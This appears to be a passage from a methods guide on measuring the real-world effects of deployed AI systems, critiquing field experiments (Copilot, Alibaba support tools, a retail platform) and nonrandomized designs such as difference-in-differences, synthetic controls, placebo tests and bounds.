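The plan should specify which outcomes to check, when to check them, what threshold triggers a pause, and who can pause the rollout. For example, before each new district gets the assistant, the benefits office could have someone outside the project team check whether more claimants are giving up, and pause the rollout if the increase crosses the threshold. Some events, such as a death the system may have caused, should trigger a pause without any statistical test.

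When a measure crosses a threshold, a team can investigate before deciding whether to withdraw the system. UW Health's vendor could change the scribe without notice, so Afshar and Baumann's team monitored documentation and usage data over rolling two-week periods. When the data shifted significantly, they looked for the cause and discussed it with operational staff.

Stopping early also tends to exaggerate the estimated harm, because a study is more likely to cross the threshold when chance has made the harm look larger than it is. The operator should therefore treat the estimate as probably too high and keep following the people who have already used the system.

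## Economic field experiments in firms

Before launching an AI tool, a company often runs a randomized trial, and economists analyze the data afterwards. Workers in these trials do their ordinary jobs for their ordinary pay, and company records cover almost everyone in the treatment and control groups. But the company decides what to test, how long to test it and which results to release.

### Coding assistants in 2022 and 2023

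*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyzes three trials of GitHub Copilot, a different product from the Microsoft 365 Copilot that Dillon and colleagues studied. The outcome was the number of pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to review. The results are now out of date because GitHub Copilot then only suggested ways to complete the code a developer was typing, whereas later agents can carry out whole tasks.

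| Company | Trial | Developers | Effect of use on completed tasks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Sept 2022–Apr 2023 | 1,746 | +27% | +2% to +53% |
| Accenture | Jul–Dec 2023 | 320 | +18% | −19% to +55% |
| Unnamed electronics manufacturer | Sept–Oct 2023 | 3,054 | +54% | −30% to +138% |
| Combined | | 4,867 analyzed | +26% | +6% to +46% |

The combined estimate is 26.08%, with a standard error of 10.3 points. It measures the effect on compliers, the developers who used Copilot because their company offered it. At Microsoft, where developers had averaged 0.86 pull requests a week, this is about one more pull request a month. Cui and colleagues excluded some participants, mostly Microsoft staff who were not software developers, so the total is lower than the sum of the rows.

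The estimate is imprecise despite the thousands of developers, partly because output varies so much from week to week and partly because the treatment and control groups differed little in their use of Copilot. Only 8.5% of the Microsoft developers with access signed up in the first two weeks. Reminders in February 2023 raised this to 42.5%, but by April developers in the control group were asking for Copilot, and Microsoft ended the trial early. The manufacturer supplied more than half of the developers but gets only 6% of the weight in the combined estimate, because its last teams got access only six weeks after the first teams did.

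Accenture also began a second trial but abandoned it after laying off 42% of the participants. The rough estimate is a 39% fall in pull requests, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. Including this estimate lowers the combined effect to 21%.

METR avoided counts such as pull requests in its developer experiments, and the evidence on the quality of the pull requests is mixed. At Microsoft, reviewers approved a larger share of the code. At Accenture, developers who used Copilot compiled their code 92% more often, but the share of attempts that succeeded fell by 17%. Since about half of the attempts had failed before, these figures imply that failures more than doubled. The extra failures could reflect harmless trial and error or worse code. The experiments didn't track code after it entered the project, so they can't show whether more bugs reached users.

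### Suggested replies at Alibaba

Two trials at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, provide more evidence on side effects. Both involved workers who answer customers' messages on its Taobao marketplace. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the earlier one, which ran from January 23 to February 19, 2024. At the start of each chat, the AI tool drafted a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a proposed solution, which the worker could send, edit or ignore. Alibaba gave the tool to a random 2,895 of 5,940 workers, all with less than a year in the job.

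| Outcome | Typical level | Effect of access | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | 36 seconds | −8% | −10% to −6% |
| Length of chat | 466 seconds | −1.1% | −2.1% to −0.1% |
| Customer rating (1 to 5) | 3.46 | +0.04 | +0.01 to +0.08 |
| Ratings of 1 or 2 | 35% | −1.2 points | −2.2 to −0.2 |
| Same problem raised again within three days | 38% | 0.0 points | −0.4 to +0.4 |

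Customers liked the chats slightly more but came back with the same problem just as often. The study covered about 2.6 million chats, enough to make it unlikely that repeat contacts changed by more than about 0.4 points. Ni and colleagues point out that the tool gave workers no new powers, such as the power to grant refunds outside the rules. Scoring the drafts on a benchmark couldn't have shown that they made customers happier without solving more of their problems.

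Workers with access used the drafts in about 29% of their chats on an average day. The estimated effects of using the drafts, including a rise of 0.18 points in ratings, are therefore roughly four times as large as the effects of having access to them.

Ni and colleagues claim that the tool helped the weakest workers and harmed the best. They divided workers into fifths by their average rating before the trial. The table compares the estimated effects with the simple change in ratings among workers who got the tool.

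| Rating before the trial | Change among workers with the tool | Estimated effect of access |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | +0.80 | +0.81 |
| Second fifth | +0.26 | +0.19 |
| Middle fifth | +0.14 | +0.08 |
| Fourth fifth | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Highest fifth | −0.16 | −0.28 |

Regression to the mean would produce some of this pattern even if the tool did nothing. The average worker had only about 37 ratings before the trial, so chance could easily move a worker's average by 0.3 points. The lowest fifth therefore included many unlucky workers whose ratings would have recovered without the tool, and the highest fifth included many lucky ones.

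Comparing workers with and without the tool in the same fifth would remove the problem, but the model does not appear to make this comparison. If it did, subtracting the second column from the first would give the change among control workers, which would be about zero in the lowest fifth and a rise of 0.12 in the highest. Regression to the mean produces the reverse pattern. The reported model adjusts for each worker and each day, but not for how ratings in each fifth would have changed without the tool.

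Ni and colleagues also found that top workers with the tool spent more time in other chats and replied more slowly, which they interpret as a sign that the tool disrupted the workers' routine. Those estimates come from the same kind of model, so they may share the problem. The average effects across all workers do not depend on dividing workers into fifths. Until someone repeats the analysis within each fifth, managers have little reason to withhold the tool from their best workers.

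### An AI agent with human supervisors

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports on the later Alibaba trial, which tested an agent that talked to customers itself. The trial covered 647 workers from August 15 to 31, 2024. Alibaba's software labelled about 6% of chats as standard enough for the agent. The trial randomly assigned 302 workers to supervise the agent on these chats and handle the rest themselves, while the other 345 handled every chat. An algorithm called in the supervisor when the agent got stuck or the customer grew frustrated, and supervisors could also step in on their own.

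| Effect of the deployment | Eligible chats | Chats workers still handled | All chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of chat | −15% | −1.8% | −3.1% |
| Customer rating | −0.41 (−0.64 to −0.19) | +0.09 (+0.03 to +0.16) | +0.06 (−0.01 to +0.12) |
| Same problem raised again within seven days (points) | +2.3 (−0.6 to +5.2) | +0.2 (−0.6 to +1.0) | +0.3 (−0.5 to +1.1) |

Ratings fell by 0.41 points in chats eligible for the agent and rose by 0.09 points in the rest. Because only 6% of chats were eligible, the overall average still rose by about 0.06 points (0.06 × (−0.41) + 0.94 × 0.09 ≈ +0.06). If the agent took half of all chats and the two effects stayed the same, the average rating would fall by about 0.16 points.

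The improvement in the other chats is a side effect that a test of the agent alone could not have found. In the chats they still handled themselves, supervisors switched away less often and spent about six fewer seconds per chat attending to other customers. Pay may have contributed, since Wang and colleagues report that workers earned a quality bonus on the chats they had to handle themselves but only a payment per chat on eligible ones.

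Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the agent had little effect on whether problems got solved is too strong for eligible chats. The interval includes an increase of 5 points in repeat contacts, and the increase was statistically significant when they analyzed the data by hour instead of by day. Repeat contacts also miss customers who give up, since they look the same in the data as customers whose problems were solved.

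To see where ratings fell, they compared the agent's 11,069 chats with similar chats handled by control workers.

| How the agent's chat went | Share | Length | Rating | Raised again (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent finished alone | 35% | −48% | −0.86 | −0.6 |
| Algorithm detected a problem beyond the agent | 44% | +21% | −0.01 | +0.4 |
| Algorithm detected a frustrated customer | 9% | +50% | −0.93 | +6.0 |
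| Supervisor stepped in first | 12% | +10% | −0.52 | −3.2 |

The paper gives the first fall in length as 64.6%, but that number is a coefficient from a model of the logarithm of time, equivalent to a 48% fall. The other lengths in the table use the same conversion.

Wang and colleagues emphasize the frustrated customers and recommend earlier intervention. But few chats involved them, and weighting each fall in rating by its share of chats suggests that about two-thirds of the overall drop came from chats the agent finished alone, which earlier intervention would not change.

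These comparisons are also weaker than the main results because Alibaba randomized workers, not how their chats went. A customer who became frustrated with the agent may have been harder to please from the start. The researchers matched chats on 12 characteristics, but the control chats don't show which customers would have become frustrated with an agent.

The agent dates from 2024, so the share of chats that needed a human is a poor guide to current systems. A newer study, *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju, 2025), reports that people working with an AI agent each produced about 50% more advertisements than people working with another person, with better text but worse images. *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work*, a registry entry for an experiment in a large enterprise, lists dates of February 17 to 27, 2026, which leaves little time for slow side effects to appear.

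### Seven uses of AI at an online retailer

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) studies a large international shopping platform that tested generative AI in seven parts of its business between September 2023 and June 2024. Using AI to refine shoppers' search queries raised sales by 2.9%, and adding AI-written product descriptions raised them by 2.1%. Using AI for marketing messages and advertisement titles had no statistically significant effect on sales, though the estimate for titles was −4.5%. The platform's own analysts reported that AI translation raised customers' satisfaction with live support by 5.2%, but they gave no measure of uncertainty.

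The largest gain came from a chatbot that answered questions before a purchase. Its size depended heavily on what the chatbot replaced.

| Service offered | Compared with | Effect on sales | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | A message that no help was available | +16% | +5% to +28% |
| Chatbot | Human staff | +4% | −6% to +14% |
| Chatbot with human backup | A message that no help was available | +25% | +12% to +38% |
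| Chatbot with human backup | Human staff | +12% | 0% to +23% |

A seller that already employs human staff should use the second or fourth row. The 16% figure applies to sellers who would otherwise offer no help.

Higher sales can be a sign of harm if the AI misleads people into buying. Fang and colleagues checked for this by tracking returns for a year after purchase, and found no increase in the share of orders returned. For product descriptions, the share fell by 3.9%. This is some evidence against harm, but the comparison covers only people who bought something, and the AI changed who those people were. Measuring returns per shopper across everyone in each group would preserve the random comparison. Some unhappy customers may also have kept a product because returning it was too much trouble.

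One of the reported successes may have hurt customers. When a customer asks a bank to reverse a payment, the seller can contest the request. An AI agent that writes these defenses raised sellers' success rate by 15%. Each additional success for a seller is a loss for a customer, and the success rate does not measure how many of those customers had valid complaints.

### What companies choose to test and release

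The platform's managers chose these seven uses because they looked feasible and valuable, so the results don't represent AI in business generally. The sample of companies is also selective. According to *Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy* (2026), companies willing to run field experiments tend to be large and well-resourced, so the smaller workplaces where most people work go unstudied.

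Companies also control when the comparison ends. The day after the trial finished, Alibaba gave all workers each of its tools, including the agent that had lowered ratings on eligible chats. This left no workers without the tools to compare against over a longer period.

Outsiders often can't check the data. The retail platform withheld chat transcripts, so Fang and colleagues could not look for misleading answers. *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning* (Bloom and Moore, 2026) is a registered study of AI tools for sales and support staff at a large technology firm. The firm ran the trial in 2024 and 2025, but the researchers did not register the study until May 2026. They direct the analysis code, but the firm's team runs it and gives them only aggregate results.

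Selective release could seriously distort the published record. Suppose many companies run trials of a tool that has no effect, each trial has a standard error of 10 percentage points, and the companies release only statistically significant gains. One trial in 40 would be released, and the released trials would show an average gain of about 23%. There is no direct evidence that this happened with the trials described here, and several of them include unfavorable results, such as the agent's lower ratings and Accenture's failed builds. But nobody outside the companies knows how many other trials they ran. Registering every trial before it starts would at least reveal how many never produced a public result.

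### Customers, jobs and wages

Few of these trials followed customers for long. Alibaba's measures of repeat contact cover three or seven days, and Fang and colleagues had no data on whether shoppers stayed with the platform. Bloom and Moore plan to measure customers' satisfaction, later dealings with the firm and business success. Their design allows this because each customer speaks only to staff in one group. In a trial that randomizes only workers, a customer may deal with both groups over the following year, and analysts then can't attribute the customer's later behavior to either one.

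Effects on jobs are harder to measure because an experiment that randomizes workers within a company can't detect them. If an AI tool leads the company to cancel 100 planned hires, workers with and without the tool face the same hiring freeze, so comparing them shows no effect. The people who would have been hired are in neither group. The comparison would also miss a pay cut that applied to everyone.

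The retail platform's translation tool shows how this could happen. It helps support staff in the Philippines, who work in English, serve customers who write in other languages. Native speakers in each market cost the platform about three times as much as these staff. Better translation could reduce demand for them, but the trial compared only customers whom the Filipino staff served with the tool and customers they served without it.

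### From faster tasks to a more productive firm

An improvement in one task can have a much smaller effect on the whole job. Alibaba's suggested replies cut the time needed to identify a problem by 8%, but they shortened the whole chat by only 1.1% because this step is a small part of it. Shorter chats also do not necessarily reduce the company's costs. In the agent trial, Alibaba paid workers per chat, including for chats the agent handled, so shorter chats did not by themselves lower its wage bill.

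Bottlenecks can also cancel a gain. Suppose a team's developers write 100 pull requests a week and its senior staff have time to review at most 100. If AI raises the number written to 126, the team will still complete only 100, and the queue will grow by 26 a week. A trial that gives AI to a few developers would miss this, because the reviewers could handle the small increase. The developers with AI might also get more of the reviewers' time at their colleagues' expense, which would make the tool look better than it is.

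Savings on a set task may not carry over to the rest of a job either. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, an experiment with 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble, individuals with AI matched teams without it at developing product ideas. The company could not safely conclude from this that it needs fewer people, because its employees also have to test the ideas, win support for them and bring the products to market.

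Analysts also can't simply add up the gains from several tools. Fang and colleagues added the four positive estimates at the retail platform and got about $5 in extra sales per consumer per year. That sum is right only if each effect lasts all year and the tools don't compete for the same purchases. A shopper persuaded by the chatbot, for example, might have bought the same item after a better search. The sum is also a revenue figure, with no deduction for the cost of the goods or the AI. The paper was listed in April 2026 as *Generative AI and Firm Productivity*, but its later title, which refers to "sales productivity", describes the evidence better.

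The effect on a firm can also be larger than task-level results suggest, because these trials mostly add AI to an existing way of working. A company that hires more reviewers or redesigns its products around the tool may gain more. Buteau's *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work* describes a 2026 working paper by Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning on a field experiment with 515 startups. The results suggest that firms gain when teams learn where to reorganize their work around AI, and that access to the tools is not enough. Studying whole firms captures bottlenecks and hiring decisions that a comparison of coworkers misses, but each firm then counts as one observation, however many people it employs.

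## Synthetic controls and other estimates without randomization

An AI system often reaches a whole platform or country on a single day, or reaches a firm's staff in an order that managers choose. Because access is not random in either case, analysts have to build a comparison from places or people without the system, and rely on an assumption about what these have in common with the ones that got it.

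### Difference-in-differences

The simplest method compares changes instead of levels:

effect = (treated group after − treated group before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before)

Difference-in-differences allows the treated and comparison groups to start at different levels, because subtracting each group's earlier average outcome removes any lasting difference between them. It assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the system, the treated group's average outcome would have changed by the same amount as the comparison group's. Analysts can't check this assumption directly. They can check whether the two groups' outcomes moved together before the launch, but the outcomes may still have diverged afterward for reasons unrelated to the system.

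*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) used this method to study an assistant that suggested replies to customer support workers at a large US software company. The assistant used GPT-3 and reached most of its users between autumn 2020 and early 2021, so the results are dated. Of the 5,172 workers in the data, 1,636 got the assistant. Managers chose who got it, and a shortage of trainers staggered the start dates.

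Workers with the assistant resolved an average of 2.5 customer problems an hour, compared with 1.7 among workers who never got it. But the workers who got it had already been resolving 2.0 an hour without it. After adjusting for month and location, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated a gain of 0.47 problems an hour, or 24%. When they also adjusted for each worker's usual performance and months of experience, the estimate fell to 0.30, or 15%. More than a third of the first estimate therefore reflected who the users were and how long they had done the job.

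If managers gave the assistant earlier to workers who were improving unusually fast, even 15% would be too high. As a check, the researchers replaced each worker's own starting date with the date the assistant first reached the worker's team, and the estimated gain rose to 0.55 an hour, or about 28%. The higher estimate gives no sign that favoritism inflated the result, but the difference between the two estimates makes the size of the gain less certain than 15% alone suggests.

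Customers' survey ratings barely changed on average, but the quality of the most skilled workers' chats fell slightly. Some subcontractors didn't consistently record whether problems were resolved, so the main results cover only part of the workforce.

### Staggered starting dates

When groups start using a system at different times, the usual regression can give a biased estimate, for the same reason as in a stepped wedge. It partly compares a group that has just received the system with groups that already have it. If a harm grows with use, outcomes in those earlier groups are still getting worse, so the system can appear harmless or even helpful.

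Newer estimators avoid this by comparing each group only with groups that have not started yet or never will. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried several of them and got results similar to those of the standard regression, so this problem does not explain their findings.

### A writing tool on Change.org

The petition site Change.org gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada full access to an AI writing tool eleven weeks before users in Australia. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) used Australia as the comparison group in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*.

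Access to the tool added 54 words to the median petition, which had been 110 words long, and raised the average similarity between petitions by 23%. Independent raters scored petitions written with access about 0.9 standard deviations higher on both writing quality and persuasiveness. A benchmark that scored the drafts would have shown a large improvement.

The petitions did not attract more support. The share that received a comment within 30 days fell by an estimated 2.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 1.3. Only about 35% of petitions ever get a comment, so a fall of 6.4 points would mean that nearly a fifth of the petitions that would otherwise have got one did not. It would therefore be too reassuring to report that support did not change.

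Change.org had better evidence than Corpus and colleagues had, because it ran a 26-week A/B test of the tool before the full launch. The researchers had to leave those weeks out because outsiders could not tell which users had the tool.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Analysts can also learn from a sudden loss of access. On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and the service returned about four weeks later. Three papers compare software developers' public activity on the code-hosting site GitHub in Italy with activity in neighbouring or similar countries. Kreitmeir and Raschky published *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* in 2023 and replaced it in 2024 with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*. The third paper is *Beyond Code* (2025), by Bonabi, Bana and colleagues.

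| Analysis | Developers, all countries | Period after the ban began | Estimated effect of losing ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Over 8,000 | Two working days | About 50% fewer developers with a software release, among those listing an employer or other organization |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Over 36,000 | Four working days | No clear effect on output overall; a small rise among less experienced developers |
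| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 | Four weeks of the ban and four weeks after | 6.4% less output |

The fall of 50% is the weakest of these results. Releases are rare, so the share of developers who released something on a given day fell from about 2.4% to 1.2%, and this was the only significant result among eight estimates for those two days. The 2024 analysis measured the chance that a developer did any productive work on a given day, and its interval runs from a fall of about 4% to a rise of about 9%. The later finding of a 6.4% fall may still be right, because it covers a longer period and measures how much work developers did.

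All three analyses have only one treated country. Anything else that happened in Italy during those weeks, such as a strike or a large conference, would look like an effect of the ban, and adding more Italian developers would not fix this. Kreitmeir and Raschky assumed that the main uncertainty came from differences between individual developers when calculating their standard errors, so their intervals are probably too narrow. However, they repeated the analysis for the week before Easter 2022, when there was no ban, and found no comparable pattern.

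Many Italians also got around the ban. On the first working day, searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, rose by 52 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Other AI tools, including GitHub Copilot, were still available. Estimates based on the ban therefore measure the effect of making ChatGPT harder to reach, which may be much smaller than the effect of having no AI.

Losing a tool can also have a different effect from never having had it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that during outages of the support assistant, workers who had used it still performed better than they had before it arrived. The workers had apparently learned from it, so their performance during an outage is a poor estimate of Y(0).

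### Building a synthetic control

A single comparison country, such as France or Australia, may be a poor match for the treated country. A synthetic control instead uses a weighted average of several untreated units, called donors. Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal introduced the method in 2003 to estimate the economic cost of conflict in the Basque Country. *Counterfactual Optimal Action Trees (COAT)* (2026) applies it to each market in a pilot of an algorithmic policy.

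If Y₁ₜ is the treated unit's outcome in period t and Yⱼₜ is donor j's, the analyst chooses the weights wⱼ that minimize

Σ over periods before the launch of (Y₁ₜ − Σⱼ wⱼYⱼₜ)²,

where every weight is zero or more and the weights sum to one.

Suppose a region introduces an AI system after period 2, and two other regions do not.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 (after launch) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated region | 10 | 12 | 17 |
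| Donor A | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| Donor B | 14 | 16 | 20 |
| Synthetic control (⅔ A + ⅓ B) | 10 | 12 | 14 |

In period 1, the weights must satisfy 8w + 14(1 − w) = 10, so w = 2/3. The same weights also match period 2 exactly, giving 12. In period 3 the counterfactual is (2/3 × 11) + (1/3 × 20) = 14, and the estimated effect is 17 − 14 = +3. Difference-in-differences with equally weighted donors would give +2.5, because it would put more weight on donor B, which grew faster.

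The limits on the weights keep the counterfactual within the range of real donors, so some units have no good match. If the treated region had scored 20 and then 22, no weighted average of A and B could have matched those scores.

The reasoning behind the method is that if a mixture of donors follows the treated unit through many ups and downs, it probably responds to the same underlying forces. Two periods are far too few to establish this. With many donors and a short history, some mixture will match the treated unit by luck and then diverge from it after the launch.

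Synthetic control estimates can also depend on the software used. In simulations reported in *Synthetic Control Misconceptions* (2026), the default settings in R and Stata could produce substantially different results, especially when the treated unit did not closely resemble the donors. Analysts should state which implementation they used and report results from another.

Synthetic difference-in-differences combines synthetic control with difference-in-differences. It chooses weights for the donors and for the earlier periods, and lets the treated unit and its synthetic control differ by a constant amount. A region whose score rose from 20 to 22 could therefore use donors A and B, because they also rose by two points.

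### Placebo tests

With one treated unit, the usual formula for a standard error does not apply, so analysts check how unusual the gap between the treated unit and its synthetic control is. They pretend that one donor got the system, build a synthetic control for it from other untreated units, and measure the gap after the supposed launch. They divide this by the gap before the launch, because a badly matched donor would have a large gap anyway. They repeat this for every donor and rank the treated unit's ratio among all the ratios.

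With 19 donors there are 20 ratios. If the system had no effect and each unit were equally likely to have the largest ratio, the treated unit would have it one time in 20. The p-value therefore cannot be lower than 1/20, however large the effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a threshold of 0.005, which would take 199 donors to reach. In the two-region example the lowest possible p-value is 1/3.

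Placebo tests are weak at detecting harm when there are few donor regions. If one of 19 donors had an unrelated crisis that year, a real harm in the treated region might rank only second among the 20 estimated effects, giving a p-value of 0.10. The p-value is also only a rough guide, because nobody chose the treated region at random.

*The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) applied the method to arXiv, where researchers post papers before publication. From January to August 2026, arXiv's mathematics section listed 47,127 papers, 33.5% more than a year earlier. A weighted average of 18 other sections predicted 42,113, so mathematics was 11.9% above its synthetic control. Mathematics had the largest ratio among the 15 sections with a good enough match, which gives a p-value of 1/15, or 0.067, the lowest possible with 15 sections.

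Nee and colleagues also tried false launch dates. For the same months of 2023, 2024 and 2025, the method produced gaps of +1.1%, +1.9% and −6.6%. The 2026 surge is larger than any of these, but the 2025 gap is more than half its size.

### False launch dates on Reddit

Testing false dates is especially informative when many years of data exist. Estimates of ChatGPT's effect on question-and-answer sites range from a 25% fall in activity on Stack Overflow, a site for programmers, to no fall in some Reddit communities. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared three kinds of Reddit community with 90 hobby communities, then repeated the analysis at 66 false dates from before ChatGPT existed.

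| Communities | Change in posts at ChatGPT's launch | Average at earlier dates | Range at earlier dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical advice, such as law or money | +5% | 0% | −12% to +10% |
| Personal support, such as grief | −2% | +11% | −17% to +27% |
| Curiosity, such as "explain this simply" | −18% | −18% | −25% to −10% |

The curiosity communities had been shrinking at the same rate for years before ChatGPT launched. An analyst who looked only at the launch could easily have attributed the fall in posts, which had a p-value of 0.002, to ChatGPT.

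Ibrahim and Zaki conclude that posts seeking practical advice fell by no more than 3.4%. This limit seems too precise, because when they tested the method on false dates, when nothing had happened, it still produced changes of up to 12% in these communities. An unrelated rise could therefore have hidden a moderate fall. They also say that every group's result matches its earlier trend, but support communities had been gaining about 11% a year on hobby communities and then stopped. That change is within the range of the false-date results, so it is weak evidence that people in distress turned from other people to chatbots, but such a shift would be an important side effect.

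The Reddit study also does not refute the large fall on Stack Overflow. Programmers may have switched to AI sooner than people with legal or medical questions, and the study's false dates measure drift only on Reddit.

Studying a longer period does not solve the problem, because analysts then have more alternative causes to rule out. By 2024 and 2025, advice communities had gained 24% relative to hobby communities, but Google had meanwhile signed a licensing deal with Reddit and started showing AI summaries in its search results.

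### When the comparison group has AI too

All of these methods need units without the system, and such units are becoming scarce. The physicists and computer scientists in Nee and colleagues' donor sections also use AI. If AI raised output by 10% in those fields and by 23% in mathematics, the synthetic control would include the 10% increase, and the gap would be about 12% (1.23/1.10 − 1). AI's effect on mathematics could therefore be much larger than the observed gap. It could also be zero, if something else drew papers to mathematics. So Nee and colleagues describe their result as the extra growth of mathematics relative to other fields, and use separate evidence to argue that AI caused it.

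Inside firms, the people without AI are increasingly those who chose not to use it. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied Microsoft engineers who used Claude Code or GitHub Copilot CLI, two coding agents, in the week of January 5, 2026. Over the next 16 weeks, these engineers completed 24% more pull requests (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%) than a model predicted from the output of colleagues who never used either agent. With a false launch date in October 2025, the estimate was −1.1%, so the users' output had not already been rising relative to their colleagues'.

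That check does not cover engineers who tried an agent because they were about to start a project with a lot of coding. The comparison group has another problem, which is that membership depends on what engineers did after the launch. An engineer who moved into a role with less coding in February would probably complete fewer pull requests and be less likely to try an agent. Having such engineers in the comparison group would lower the prediction and make the agents look better.

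Both groups already had older AI coding tools, so the 24% would in any case be the effect of adding agents to those tools. Once AI is everywhere, analysts often can't estimate more than this kind of added effect. Some places will still lack a particular product, and analysts can use them to estimate what it adds to the AI people already have, but not the effect of AI as a whole.

### Checks against randomized trials

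Researchers can test these methods against the result of a randomized trial. They replace the trial's control group with people from outside the trial and see how close the new estimate comes to the original.

The best-known example uses a US job-training programme, which Robert LaLonde first studied this way in 1986. In the version of the data used by *Looking Forward to Constructing Better Causal Comparisons* (2026), the randomized comparison shows that training raised the average annual earnings of 185 men by $1,794. An unadjusted comparison of the same men with 15,992 men from a national survey suggests that training cut their earnings by about $8,500. The men in the survey were much better off to begin with.

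The trial's own estimate has a standard error of $670, so its 95% interval runs from about $480 to $3,110, and a badly biased method could produce an estimate inside that range. *Caliper Synthetic Matching* (2024) uses a test where the true effect is known. It takes Brazilian schools that applied for a programme but were randomly assigned to go without it, and compares them with schools outside the trial. Neither group had the programme, so a good method should estimate an effect close to zero.

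An organization with a holdout group could run the same check on an AI system by comparing that group with sites or customers outside the study that also lack the system. Any difference would show how far off an estimate can be when it uses the outside group for comparison instead of the holdout group.

Two of the deployments above included a randomized phase, but neither provides a proper check on the nonrandomized estimates. The support company ran a trial with about 50 workers in August 2020. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no record of who was in its control group, so they compared the workers who got the assistant with everyone else who lacked it. The results resembled their main estimates, but the comparison was no longer randomized. Outside researchers could not access Change.org's A/B test.

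Comparing separate studies is less informative. Murphy-Hill and colleagues list field experiments in which AI had no significant effect on merged pull requests and one in which it increased their number. Results from the observational studies they list range from no effect to increases of over 60%. The wider range of the observational results may not come from bias alone, because the studies cover different tools, firms and years.

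The two kinds of estimate can also agree on the average effect because errors in different subgroups cancel out. *Uncovering Bias Mechanisms in Observational Studies* (2025) describes methods that compare the estimates within subgroups and search for groups of patients where they diverge. Such comparisons matter when side effects fall on a minority of people.

### Bounding the effect of a decision aid

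When no comparison supports a single estimate of the effect, analysts can sometimes still calculate its lowest and highest possible values. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that advise a human decision-maker, such as a doctor or judge. The method uses a randomized trial of an older model to bound the results of a new one that nobody has tried.

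The method's central assumption, counterfactual correctness, is that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one for the same person. The method also assumes that when a model gives a neutral output, such as no alert, the model's general accuracy does not affect the outcome. When two models give the same non-neutral prediction, people rely more on the more accurate model, which improves outcomes if the prediction is right and worsens them if it is wrong.

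Suppose a hospital tested an alert system in a trial and now has a new version. It runs the new version on the trial's records and finds three groups of patients.

| Patients | Share | Recovered in the trial | Lowest possible with new version | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither version raises an alert | 70% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Only the new version raises an alert, correctly | 20% | 60% | 60% | 100% |
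| Only the new version raises an alert, wrongly | 10% | 90% | 0% | 90% |
| Everyone | 100% | 77% | 68% | 85% |

A correct alert cannot lead to worse outcomes than the old version's failure to alert, so recovery in the second group is at least 60%. Recovery in the third group is at most 90%, because a false alert cannot lead to better outcomes than correctly giving no alert. The new version's effect compared with the old one is therefore between −9 and +8 percentage points. The hospital cannot rule out harm, but any harm would have to come from false alerts. Without the assumption about correct predictions, recovery could be anywhere from 56% to 86%.

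Zhang and colleagues tested the method in a simulation based on an experiment in which judges saw risk scores before setting bail. The outcome was a score from 0 to 1 that rewarded appearing in court and penalized requiring bail. When a retrained model raised alerts for 46% of defendants instead of 28%, the bounds on the outcome were 0.62 and 0.74, and the true value was 0.73. When a lower threshold led to alerts for 80%, the bounds widened to 0.43 and 0.76. An earlier method gave ranges two to three times as wide in both cases.

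The method can also work without a trial, by using records from before any AI system was in use as a control group that received no alerts. In the simulation, this gave ranges 0.14 wide for a model with few alerts and 0.45 wide for one with many. The method is therefore an option when a system is about to reach everyone at once, although the records must still describe the people and conditions in the deployment.

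Analysts must know the correct answer for each person, and the prediction must not change that answer. These conditions are easier to meet for a diagnosis that doctors can confirm later than for a forecast of an event that people then try to prevent. In a trial with at least two models, analysts can partly test the central assumption by comparing outcomes among people for whom one model was right and the other wrong. If these people did worse with the model that was right, the assumption is false, but passing the test does not prove it true.

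The assumption also rules out some side effects. For example, an alert that correctly identifies a slow-growing tumour may lead to unnecessary surgery. An analyst who suspects this kind of harm should drop the assumption for correct alerts, which in the hospital example lowers the bottom of the range from 68% to 56%.

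## Correcting for effects that spread to the comparison group

Most of the designs so far, randomized or not, estimate Y(0) from people who lack the AI system. This works only if the system doesn't affect those people. When one unit's treatment changes another unit's outcome, which is called interference, even a perfectly executed randomized experiment can give the wrong estimate of the effect of full deployment.

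### Two thousand freelancers and 200 jobs

On a hypothetical platform, 2,000 freelancers compete for 200 jobs a month. Nobody can win more than one job, so each freelancer has a 10% chance. The platform gives 1,000 of them, chosen at random, an AI tool for writing applications. That month, the freelancers with the tool win 120 jobs and the other 1,000 win 80. The success rates are 12% and 8%, so the estimated effect is +4 percentage points.

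If the platform then gives the tool to everyone, clients will still offer 200 jobs, and the average success rate will go back to 10%, so the global effect is zero. The randomization was sound, and 4 points is a fair estimate of what one more freelancer would gain from the tool while half of the others have it. But users gained only 2 points over the original 10%, and the other 2 points of the difference are what non-users lost.

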